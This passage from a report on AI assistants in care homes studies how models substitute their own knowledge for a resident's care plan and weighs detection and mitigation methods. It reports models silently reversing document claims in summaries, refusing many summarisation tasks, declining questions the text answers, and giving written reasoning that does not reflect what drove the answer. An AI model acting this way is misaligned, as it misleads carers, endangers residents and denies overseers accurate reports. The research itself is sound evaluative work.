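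*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) looked for this behavior in Command R+, a model used for RAG. The researchers took statements the model had already made with citations, added them to other documents and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered documents in up to 57% of cases. It could have read the added statement before answering, so this figure doesn't measure the share of citations that are unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the test with an added control.

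When Mr Grant's plan said three days, a citation to it would have been correct even if the model had not used the plan. Once the plan says five days, a carer will notice the mismatch only if they follow the citation instead of taking it as proof. Line selection avoids a mismatch in wording because the carer sees the source text itself.

A carer could also ask the model whether it used the plan. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, examined what determines the reply to this kind of question in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As a model answers, it stores intermediate results for every word it has processed. After the model had answered, the researchers removed or replaced the stored results for the document, then asked the model where its answer had come from. This never changed the reply. When they instead replaced the stored results for the question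 and answer with those from a run that used a different document, the reply switched in every eligible case.

A model's reply about which source it used therefore depends on traces it left while answering, so the reply isn't simply a guess made afterwards. But Afendulev and colleagues do not establish that such replies are accurate in general, and they included only runs that began with the expected reply. When a document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models named the document as their source, although they could also answer "Paris" without it. Similarly, when an assistant says it used the care plan, this may mean only that the plan contained the same answer the assistant gave.

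A model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer either. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote out the answer implied by the text they were given, their own answer, and how they resolved any conflict. The researchers then inserted mistakes into this reasoning or cut it short. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's final answers were highly sensitive to these changes. The Claude models' answers were much less so, which means a reader could not assume that Claude's written reasoning had determined its answer. The models also wrote their "own answer" with the text in view, so it can't be treated as the answer they would have given without the text.

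### Reading reliance from inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers instead of asking the model where its answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory.

To train the detector, the researchers needed examples where they knew whether the model's answer came from memory or from the text it was given. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could name a person, place or thing without seeing the passage. They removed the name from the passage if the model could, so that it had to rely on memory, and left the name in if it couldn't, so that it had to read the passage. They did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

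| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia examples | F1 up to 0.96 |
| Other question sets, with only one source available | At least 92% accuracy |
| Text that contradicts the model's knowledge | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |
| The right answer appears in an unrelated passage, as a decoy | 72% accuracy |

The probe was much less reliable on knowledge conflicts, where substitution occurs, than on the Wikipedia examples. The decoy result is also a concern because care records often repeat the same words in different places. A more complex probe scored 54% on the decoy test, little better than chance.

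A reliable probe would be most useful when the care plan and usual practice agree, because nobody can tell from the answer which one the assistant used. When either source alone was sufficient, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the text, but researchers cannot verify that figure from the answers alone.

The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a home using ChatGPT or Claude doesn't have. Each model needs its own probe, and the probe often needs retraining when the model is updated. Brink and colleagues add that their method works less well when an answer has no clear name or term to examine. This might make an instruction such as "help her sit up before she drinks" hard to check.

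Other methods separately score how much an answer draws on the supplied text and on stored knowledge. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes errors that arise when later parts of the network add too much stored knowledge while the model gives too little weight to the retrieved text. It reports that signals from a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model can help detect errors in larger models' answers. That might avoid the problem of access, but the signals would reflect how the small model processed the text, not how the assistant did.

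*LUMINA* (2025) objects that researchers had shown earlier scores of this kind to correlate with hallucination, but had not confirmed that the scores measured the use of text and stored knowledge. A score could therefore help predict errors without showing that substitution caused them.

### What the alarms would mean for a care home

Even a checker much better than the one Masimov and colleagues audited would produce many false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a year, of which 2% are substitutions. The checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers:

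| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No substitution | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (s × d) ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of answers that are substitutions, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. False alarms outnumber correct detections because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the answers that aren't substitutions, which are a much larger group.

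The home would get nearly two alarms a day, with a real one about every other day. If each took five minutes to check, staff would spend 56 hours a year checking alarms, including 41 hours on answers that were correct. They may have time for this, but a carer who finds that almost three out of four alarms are false may start to dismiss them. If staff ignored half of the real alarms, the checker would in effect catch 90 substitutions a year instead of 180.

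Staff may also treat an unflagged answer as approved. This would usually do no harm, because only about one unflagged answer in 470 would be a substitution. But the 20 missed substitutions could concern a fluid limit or a tablet that must stay whole. If the checker caught only 40% of substitutions, about the share of known errors that a single run caught in the cardiology study, it would miss 120 instead of 20.

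If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of the other answers instead of 5%, there would be 98 false alarms, and 65% of alarms would be correct. The home could limit urgent alarms to contradictions about medicines, food, drink and moving people, and review the rest later.

If the assistant made fewer substitutions, a smaller share of the checker's alarms would be correct. If the substitution rate fell from 2% to 0.2% and the checker stayed the same, it would catch 18 of the 20 substitutions a year and raise 499 false alarms. Residents would be safer, but only about one alarm in 29 would be correct, and carers would still be interrupted more than 500 times a year.

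## How substitution can be limited, and what each method costs

Checkers raise false alarms that take up staff time, so it helps to prevent substitutions before a checker has to find them. A care home can do some of this with almost any assistant by preparing the text the model receives, writing a better prompt, keeping a list of known conflicts and setting rules for what to do when the care plan seems wrong or incomplete. Changing how the model chooses words, or retraining it, requires access to the model itself.

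### Short excerpts for one person

The first step is to give the model less text. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that every Gemini model they tested followed a condensed excerpt better than a full guideline. A home could divide each care plan into excerpts that each answer one kind of question. Mrs Hale's might include this one:

> Give Mrs Hale her tablets one at a time, each on a teaspoon of apple puree, followed by a drink thickened to Level 2. Do not give her thin fluids. Her speech and language therapist approved this instruction on 2 November. Review it by 2 February.

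The excerpt repeats the thickness from the line about drinks, so a carer who reads only the excerpt still gets the whole instruction. The review date lets the software warn her when the excerpt has expired. Writing excerpts can also reveal gaps in the plan, since whoever wrote this one should have noticed that the plan doesn't cover crushing.

The main burden is staff time. Suppose a home has 40 residents with 15 excerpts each, and 5% of the 600 excerpts change every month. If rewriting and approving an excerpt takes 10 minutes, the 30 changes take five hours a month. Missing a change could be worse than having no excerpts, because the model would receive the old instruction without the recent daily notes that might have contradicted it.

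### A hospital system that searches its own documents

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has organised a much larger collection in a similar way. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run inside the hospital's closed network since 14 September 2026. The system runs the model Kimi K2.6 on the hospital's own server as an agent, which means that the model selects which tools to use and in what order.

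The collection has 7,954 files, including hospital manuals, clinical guidelines and the national fee schedule. The team arranged them in folders, each with an index, and divided them into units that each answer one question, such as a section of a manual. The model can list a folder, search for words and open a unit, and it cites the unit's location as its source. If a search finds nothing, the model can try other words or go back to the index.

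Enda and colleagues asked the model 180 questions under three conditions, running each question three times:

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 10.7% |
| Ten passages from a single search | 81.3% |
| Tools to search and read the collection itself | 97.2% |

Most of the difference between the two kinds of search came from questions that required filtering or counting. The single search scored 16.7% on these and the agent scored 87.8%. In a care home, one such question would be "Which residents on this floor need thickened drinks?", and ten passages might not cover every resident. On simple look-up questions the scores were 96.3% and 100%, a difference that could be due to chance. "How do I give Mrs Hale her tablet?" is a look-up question, so a home with good excerpts might gain little from an agent.

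The jump from 10.7% to 97.2% is weaker evidence about substitution than it appears. Without documents, nearly all the model's correct answers were on questions where the right answer was that the information was unavailable. The model therefore had few correct answers of its own, and Enda and colleagues did not count how often it had a firm answer that contradicted a document. They also built the collection and wrote the questions, starting from drafts by Claude. They did not test the original, undivided manuals, so the results don't show how much dividing them into units helped.

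The agent averaged 26.2 seconds and seven tool calls per question. The hospital runs it on a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Few care homes could afford such a server, but a software supplier could run one for many homes. The team also found that a mistake made while converting a document had ended up in a reference answer. A care home that copies plans into excerpts should have a second person check the excerpts against the originals.

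### Telling the model to use only the supplied text

An instruction such as "Answer only from the care plan" requires very little extra processing. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction of this kind on six small models, using passages that researchers had altered to contradict well-known facts and ordinary passages that agreed with them. The instruction raised the average score on the altered passages from 60.3 to 62.5 and made no difference on the ordinary ones. It increased the amount of text the models processed by 3%.

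Such an instruction can have a much larger effect when the model has no text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which six models received questions with the note "No facts are available". They scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, but 0.035 when it limited them to the supplied facts, because they largely stopped answering from memory. This could protect Mrs Hale if a search found nothing and the software told the model so.

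A care plan that is silent on one point is harder to handle, because the model still receives a page of relevant text. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions with two versions of a text, one containing the answer and one with the key information changed or removed. The models were supposed to answer from the first and decline to answer from the second. Most answered too readily:

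| Model | Answered when the text was insufficient | Declined when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning before it answers | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Reasoning doubled the rate at which Qwen3.6-27B answered without enough information, so a care home can't assume that a "thinking" mode is safer. All of these models are much smaller than the leading assistants, which may do better.

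If carers in a home asked 10,000 questions a year and the care plans covered all but 500 of them, a model with Gemma's rates would still answer 115 of those 500. It would also decline about 710 of the 9,500 questions the plans covered, so carers would phone someone for instructions that were already in the plans.

A stricter prompt might reduce the first number but could easily increase the second. It would also block useful supplementation, such as advice to give medicines at the start of a meal. No wording can show the model whether the plan is out of date or Mrs Hale is awake. In the wound-care test by Bali and colleagues, many errors remained even when prompts included warnings against guessing.

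### Changing how the model chooses each word

Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called context-aware decoding, which calculates the scores twice, once with the document and once without it, and combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without the document

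The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. For knowledge conflicts, Shi and colleagues used a = 1. With invented scores, the method would work like this when the assistant is about to name what Mrs Hale should take her tablet with:

| Candidate | Score with the plan | Score without the plan | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| puree | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
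| water | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 |

Ordinary decoding favours "water", which scores 2.2 to 2.0 for "puree". But the plan raised the score of "puree" by 1.5 and lowered that of "water" by 0.3. The formula adds those changes a second time, which brings "puree" to 3.5 and "water" to 1.9. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "puree" would rise from 45% to 83%.

The same arithmetic strengthens an error in the chart, because the formula measures how much the chart changed each score, not whether the chart is right. Suppose Mr Reed's chart should say that he must swallow his extended-release nifedipine whole, but someone has typed "crush". If "crush" scores 2.0 with the chart and 0.5 without it, and "swallow" scores 2.2 with it and 2.5 without, the adjusted scores are again 3.5 and 1.9. Ordinary decoding would have favoured "swallow", but the adjustment makes the assistant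 recommend crushing the tablet, which is dangerous.

#### Results with old and newer models

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose supporting documents contained a substituted name. LLaMA-30B gave the name in the document 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. FLAN-T5 11B, already trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on the original documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

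Newer models gain less from context-aware decoding and can lose more accuracy. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 91.3% of the time with ordinary decoding but 70.5% with context-aware decoding at a = 1. The adjustment sometimes cut answers short, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland", or made the model copy out whole sentences. A similar cut could remove the thickened drink from Mrs Hale's instructions.

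When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, ordinary decoding gave the correct answer between 1.0% and 5.3% of the time. With context-aware decoding, this fell below 1% for all four models, as the Mr Reed example suggests.

The strength of the adjustment also matters. Lee and colleagues chose the strength using a separate set of questions and got better results, gaining 7.8 points on altered passages and losing 2.1 on ordinary ones.

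#### Successors that adjust less often

Later methods try to avoid this damage. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two from 2025. AdaCAD adjusts more strongly when the probabilities with and without the document differ more, and CoCoA takes the model's confidence into account. In tests by Lee and colleagues, AdaCAD gained 3.2 points on altered passages and lost nothing on ordinary ones. Neither method helped when the document was wrong, and the best result Jiang and colleagues recorded for either in that case was 3.3%.

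Jiang and colleagues propose a method that can also shift answers towards the model's own knowledge. At each word, it compares how confident the model is in its top choice with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the method strengthens the document's influence; otherwise, it weakens that influence. When the document was wrong, this raised the share of correct answers to between 15.8% and 33.3%. However, three of the four models followed a correct document slightly less often than with ordinary decoding. The method could pull a model that is very sure about the glass of water back towards it, which is the same weakness as letting the model overrule the plan.

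Accept-or-Repair, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, adjusts only the answers that seem to need it:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer from the passage.
2. A program checks whether the words of the answer appear in the passage, and keeps the answer if they do.
3. If they don't, the model answers again without the passage, which shows what it would say from memory.
4. The program requests up to two replacements, using context-aware decoding and then a related method. It rejects any that repeat the answer from memory when the passage favours a different one.

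The method raised the average score by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. It turned only four of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, but it processed 1.71 times as much text as ordinary decoding.

These are good results, but matching words is a weak check for care instructions. If Mrs Hale's plan said "Never give tablets with water", the program would accept "water" as an answer because the word appears in the passage. Lee and colleagues tested short answers and single sentences, and acknowledge that longer answers need a check that can handle paraphrases.

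#### What it costs to run

Context-aware decoding adds little computing when the document is long. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) shows that the model processes the question and the answer twice but the document only once. For a 1,000-word care plan, a 20-word question and an 80-word answer, the model processes about 1,200 words instead of 1,100, or 9% more.

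Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. The software needs the score the model gives each candidate word, and Jiang and colleagues note that their method can't work with services such as GPT-4 and Claude that return only text. A hospital that runs its own model, as Hokkaido's does, could use these methods, but a carer typing into ChatGPT could not.

### Training models to follow the text

Developers could instead train a model to follow supplied text more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward depended partly on whether the supplied text supported the model's answer, even if that answer looked false. The trained model did better on a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, although that test was not used in training. On average, it was slightly less accurate than a model trained for accuracy alone.

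Such training has to include care plans that don't answer the question as well as plans that conflict with general medical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that more examples with answers made models answer too readily, and more examples without answers made them decline too often. When the two kinds of example came from different collections, models could learn to recognise the collection instead of checking whether the text contained enough information to answer. For instance, if every unanswerable example in a care dataset came from hospital leaflets, a model might learn to decline questions about leaflets.

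Some training makes substitution worse. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites earlier findings that training models to follow instructions can make them rely less on the supplied text when it conflicts with their general knowledge. It also cites findings that reasoning models override explicit instructions and follow familiar patterns instead.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models only to summarise documents, some of which contained claims that the models' training had taught them to regard as false or harmful. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other made the opposite claim, which models reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 66.7% of the documents with claims that models reject, 32.3 percentage points below its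 rate for the others.

Much of this gap appeared during preference training, in which developers train a model towards the better of two answers. Across intermediate versions of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, the share of summaries on safety-related topics that reversed the document's claim without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude seldom did this (1.3%), but it refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents, which a carer would at least notice.

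Zahraei and colleagues used documents that presented false claims as the findings of large studies. There are better reasons for a model to depart from those documents than from a care plan, but a model might also treat an unusual instruction, such as Mrs Patel's fluid limit during a heatwave, as unsafe. Prompts designed to keep the summaries faithful did not close the gap, and asking models to reason first widened it for some larger models.

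### Keeping a list of known conflicts

Software can also warn the model about conflicts that people have already found. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system built to do this for ME/CFS, a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. Guidelines for the illness conflict, and the system keeps a registry of four disputed topics: graded exercise therapy, a talking therapy called CBT, diagnosis, and the illness's name.

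The registry records each guideline's position. When a question arrives, the system works as follows:

1. It compares the question with a list of trigger phrases for each dispute, including everyday wording such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS".
2. It searches ten sources and looks up the recorded positions of those it finds.
3. If the positions differ, it instructs the model to present both and name the source of each. If they agree, it tells the model so.
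4. If the question matches no trigger, it ranks the disputed passages lower, so that they don't clutter the answer.

Graded exercise therapy increases a patient's activity in fixed steps. NICE advised against it for ME/CFS in 2021, reversing its earlier guideline, so a model that had learned the older advice could confidently repeat it. When a clinician asks whether the therapy is still recommended, ARCagent answers that it is not and cites NICE. It adds that IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, has published a different interpretation of the evidence from a major trial.

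#### How much the registry helped

On 1,200 questions, the full system scored 95.3%, compared with 89.3% for a version with ordinary retrieval. Three further results make this six-point gain less impressive:

- **The model did better alone than with ordinary retrieval.** Grok-4.20, the model inside ARCagent, scored 91.1% without any documents, so the full system improved on it by 4.2 points.
- **The gain was only slightly larger where the registry should matter most.** On questions about conflicts between guidelines, the score rose from 86.2% to 92.5%, or 6.3 points. Other changes to the search probably account for much of the improvement.
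- **Human raters did not prefer it to the model alone.** A small language model graded the full set. Three medical graduate students who rated 50 question-and-answer pairs gave ARCagent 93.6% and Grok-4.20 94.1%.

Chen also writes that Grok-4.20 failed to mention NICE's position on graded exercise when it answered alone. But the answer printed in the paper cites NICE's advice against the therapy and omits the German report.

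#### A registry for a care home

A care home could keep a simpler list of the points on which a resident's plan differs from usual advice. Mrs Hale's list would start with her tablets, which she takes on apple puree instead of with water, as her therapist decided on 2 November. The words "tablet", "pill" and "medicine" would trigger a reminder to the model. Staff could build the list from the tests they run before using the assistant, adding an entry wherever the model's answer without the plan differs from the plan.

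The list should not make the assistant present both positions as equals, the way ARCagent does for clinicians. A carer giving Mrs Hale a tablet needs the instruction that applies to her, not a choice between puree and water. Staff would also have to update the list along with every plan, and a question in unexpected words ("How does she have her morning dose?") might not trigger it. The list can't help with conflicts that nobody has noticed.

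### A rule for raising concerns

None of these methods settles what the assistant should do when the plan itself seems wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the source accurately and puts any disclaimer in a separate place. The same idea suggests a rule for care instructions, which is a proposal and not an established standard:

1. State the instruction as written, with its source and date.
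2. Put any concern in a separate, labelled sentence, and give the reason for it.
3. Name the person who can resolve the concern, and a second person in case the first doesn't answer.

Four cases show how it would work:

| Case | The carer's message | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is clear | "How do I give Mrs Hale her tablet?" | "On a teaspoon of apple puree, one at a time, followed by a Level 2 drink. No thin fluids. (Care plan, 2 November)" |
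| The plan is silent | "Can I crush it?" | "The plan doesn't say. Don't crush it until the pharmacist has confirmed that you can. If the pharmacy is closed, ask the nurse on call." |
| The plan looks dangerous | "How does Mr Reed take his nifedipine?" | "His chart says to crush it. Concern: this is an extended-release tablet, and crushing it releases a day's dose at once. Don't give it until you have spoken to the pharmacist or the nurse on call." |
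| Emergency | "Mrs Hale is choking and can't breathe." | "Shout for help and call 999 now. Start the choking steps you were trained in." |

When the plan is clear, the assistant adds nothing to it. Software can enforce this by displaying the plan's lines directly, as in the line-selection method of Ive and colleagues, and letting the model write only the concern.

When the plan doesn't cover the question, the reply depends on the model recognising the gap. Many of the models Zhang and colleagues tested did this poorly. The advice not to crush the tablet in the meantime should come from a procedure the home has approved for all residents. Otherwise the assistant would be filling the gap with its own knowledge.

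The home's clinicians should decide in advance whether a carer should wait or carry on when the plan looks dangerous, especially for medicines such as insulin. Withholding one crushed tablet for an hour is probably safer than giving it, but a doubt about Mrs Hale's thickened drinks is no reason to stop thickening them.

In an emergency, the order is reversed and the instruction to get help comes first. The Hokkaido system took 19.7 seconds to find and quote the hospital's procedure for a needlestick injury, including whom to contact. That is fast enough for a needlestick but far too slow when someone can't breathe. The home should therefore approve a fixed message that appears, without any search, as soon as a carer types a phrase such as "can't breathe". The message will sometimes appear unnecessarily, for example when a carer asks about last month's choking incident, but reading one extra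 line takes her very little time.

#### What each view gains and gives up

People who want the assistant to follow instructions strictly would get the plan's exact wording every time, and a named person to contact when the plan doesn't cover something. They would have to accept that the assistant also shows concerns based on the model's own knowledge beside the plan. Some of those concerns will be wrong, and a carer who reads a mistaken warning about thickened drinks may trust the plan less, even though the instruction above it hasn't changed.

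Those who want the model to question instructions would have it report its doubts to both the carer and someone who can correct the record. The model would not replace an instruction, even when its own version was right. If nobody answered the phone at night, Mr Reed would go without his tablet, even though the model had the correct instruction, which was to give the tablet whole.

The rule helps least when the answer depends on the person's current condition. It lets the assistant refer questions it can't settle, but it also lets the assistant answer immediately when the plan is clear, before anyone has checked that Mrs Hale is awake and sitting upright. The assistant could ask about both before every answer, but carers who had to confirm them 40 times a morning would probably start typing "yes" without looking.
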